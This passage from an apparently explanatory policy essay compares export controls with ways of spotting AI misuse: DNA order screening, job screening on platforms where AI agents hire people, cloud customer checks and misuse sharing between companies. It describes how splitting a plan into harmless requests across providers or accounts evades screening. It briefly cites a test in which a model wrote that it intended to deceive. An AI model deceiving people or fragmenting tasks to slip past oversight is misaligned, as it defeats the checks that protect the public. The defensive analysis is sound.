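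The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would make screening compulsory. Tom Cotton, who also introduced the chip-tracking bill, proposed it with Amy Klobuchar in January, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to PolicyRisk's summary, providers would have to check orders and customers' identities, undergo audits and support "privacy-preserving split-order detection". Companies could be fined up to $750,000. In June, supporters of compulsory screening published an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

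The reference to split orders is unusual, since most screening rules deal with one order and one provider. Comparing orders across providers is much harder, partly because a sequence can reveal what a drug company is working on, and customers would object if competitors' suppliers could read it. A buyer may also use different names, or order from a country with no such rules. Someone who owns a benchtop machine may not need to order the DNA, so the 2024 framework also covered the machines.

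Split DNA orders are easier for investigators to link in one way, because a computer that has two fragments can check whether they belong to the same dangerous sequence, whoever ordered them, whereas the specifications of a lathe and a furnace don't show that they are for the same weapon.

### Rules about purpose

Few of these sources draw on the history of weapons procurement. Krook uses the heist film and the innocent agent, while Mehta and Deshkumar compare RentAHuman with services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs and with underground markets for fake accounts. The official documents link DNA screening to export controls. The three comparisons below, between export-control instruments and measures for AI, come from none of these sources and are more speculative.

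A catch-all clause corresponds roughly to a rule about a person's purpose in using an AI. A rule about content is more like a control list, since it forbids certain answers no matter who asks. If a plan consists of ordinary requests, only a rule about purpose can cover it, and that rule can be applied only if someone knows or suspects the purpose.

An AI model can at least ask about it every time, which a busy salesman may not do. But the customer can lie to a model just as easily, and usually doesn't have to sign anything. A model can also reject suspicious documents. Lichtenberg describes how Fortune journalists tested Vendo, a purchasing agent from Andon Labs, with a forged letter on hotel letterhead, which Vendo rejected. That test was playful, though, and a patient fraudster might do better.

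It is also unclear what an AI company knows when its logs contain every piece of a plan but nobody has looked at them together. American export officials can attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, and they warn firms against avoiding awkward facts. Here, though, no employee is aware of the plan. It would be odd to treat the company as if it had read everything, but also odd to excuse it because it chose not to look.

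Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules for screening jobs on websites where AI agents hire people. The rules, based on wording, price and the number of workers wanted, flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, and they counted only one of those flags as wrong. This probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because they wrote the rules after reading the same jobs, and their own breakdown of abuse adds up to only about 35 cases, compared with 51 supposedly correct flags. They also acknowledge that a sophisticated poster could evade the rules.

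The more serious limitation is that the rules check each job separately, so they would miss an errand that is harmless by itself. A platform can do better by reading all the jobs from one account together. The busiest software account in the study posted 20 jobs under three names, but the site's identifier still connected them. Khan's suppliers had no such identifier. Even with one, a platform would not connect the jobs if someone opened a new account for each.

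### Checking who rents the computers

Large AI models need a lot of computing power, which many customers rent from cloud companies instead of buying their own chips. The closest equivalent to an end-use check is for the cloud company to verify the customer's identity. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report some of the ones that train large models.

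A cloud company is better placed than an export control officer to detect and stop misuse. The officer may get one scheduled visit to a machine that someone else now owns. The cloud company keeps the machines in its own building and knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long. It can also cut off the service if something is wrong, whereas no government could switch off a lathe in Iraq.

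But a cloud company can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is using the computers for. Two customers can rent the same number of chips for the same period, one to train a medical model and the other to train a model for hacking. The company often promises not to look at customers' data, so it may have little to distinguish them. A front company can also rent computers as easily as it can order steel tubes, and probably faster.

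Splitting an order among providers helps some customers more than others. The chips that train a very large model normally have to exchange data quickly, so they are hard to spread across unrelated providers, but copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere. Customer checks should therefore work best against big training projects. They would probably have done little against the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the group needed only access to Claude and some ordinary software.

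### Warnings between companies

AI companies can warn one another about customers they have banned, much as governments share denial notices. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic notified industry partners as well as the authorities, and it called for more sharing of threat information. It has continued to publish reports on misuse, and an index of its September 2026 report lists 37 numbered actors.

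These warnings can identify less than denial notices can. A denial notice normally names a buyer and a particular item, but an AI company may know a customer only by an email address and a payment card. A banned customer can replace those within hours, while Iraq had to set up or buy a company.

Sharing every refusal would not work either. AI models often refuse requests, and many of the refused requests come from students, novelists or people who phrased a question badly. A shared list of refusals would produce too many false alarms, as in the worked example with a million buyers. Sharing confirmed cases of misuse makes more sense, and is closer to the Entity List than to a denial notice.

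Yet confirmed cases are those a single company has already recognised. If someone divides a plan well among several providers, each provider sees only requests that look harmless and has no reason to warn anyone. To find such a plan, the companies would have to compare requests they did not consider suspicious. Those requests also have the strongest claim to privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and a central pool of their conversations would be a tempting target for thieves and governments.

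The DNA bill points towards a narrower approach, in which companies could look for related orders without opening their records to one another. This should be easier for DNA orders than for AI requests, because fragments of a sequence fit together in a definite way, while requests from the same plan to different AI models might have no words in common. AI companies could still compare payment details or network addresses without sharing any conversations, but that would help only if the customer had reused them.

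### Records, speed and open models

An AI company can search its records far more thoroughly than any export authority could. It has the text of each request and often the finished work, whereas a licensing officer had a form and perhaps a technical drawing. It can also have an AI read millions of conversations. Export investigators had to find related orders in somebody else's files, but an AI company doesn't have that problem if both orders are in its own system.

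However, the pieces of a plan divided among AI systems and people are cheap, and there are no shipments to stop at a port. Khan had to pay his front companies' commissions, and Iraq even bought some of its suppliers. The median price on RentAHuman was $25 per worker, and a request to an AI model usually costs much less. The order for Libya took years to fill, so agencies that missed one shipment could catch another. In the espionage campaign, Claude typically did several hours of work with only a few minutes of a human operator's time. A review that takes a month may explain such an attack but come too late to prevent it.

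Export controls remain useful where a plan needs something physical, but a plan that consists entirely of software has no physical step to control. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* argues for securing DNA synthesis, which is a physical step, because safeguards on AI models are imperfect and some developers will release models without any.

Open models are the hardest part of the problem because anyone with suitable computers can run them privately once a developer has published their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. No company then receives the requests or keeps a log. The government Kemp describes, which builds simple centrifuges at home, likewise leaves few orders for anyone to connect. According to Transformer, only 3 percent of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025, and eight of the 13 that one investigation considered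 high-risk were open-source.

Investigators may have an advantage when an AI system organises the plan. Only Khan and a few associates knew most of what Libya was buying, and they did not write it down for outsiders. An agent running on a company's computers may leave a record of its instructions to every worker, and sometimes of its reasons. In the 2023 test, the model wrote in plain English that it intended to deceive. A company should not rely completely on such records, because a model's written reasoning may leave things out, and an agent running on an open model may leave no record that anyone else can see.

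The workers are the other source of evidence. An AI that needs somebody to visit a building or make a phone call has to show that person a little of what it is doing, and they may find it strange. Asher Karni's spark gap deal came to light because an informant knew of a hotline and used it. A worker on a job website would need an equally obvious place to report a strange errand, and ideally would still be paid the $25 after reporting it.
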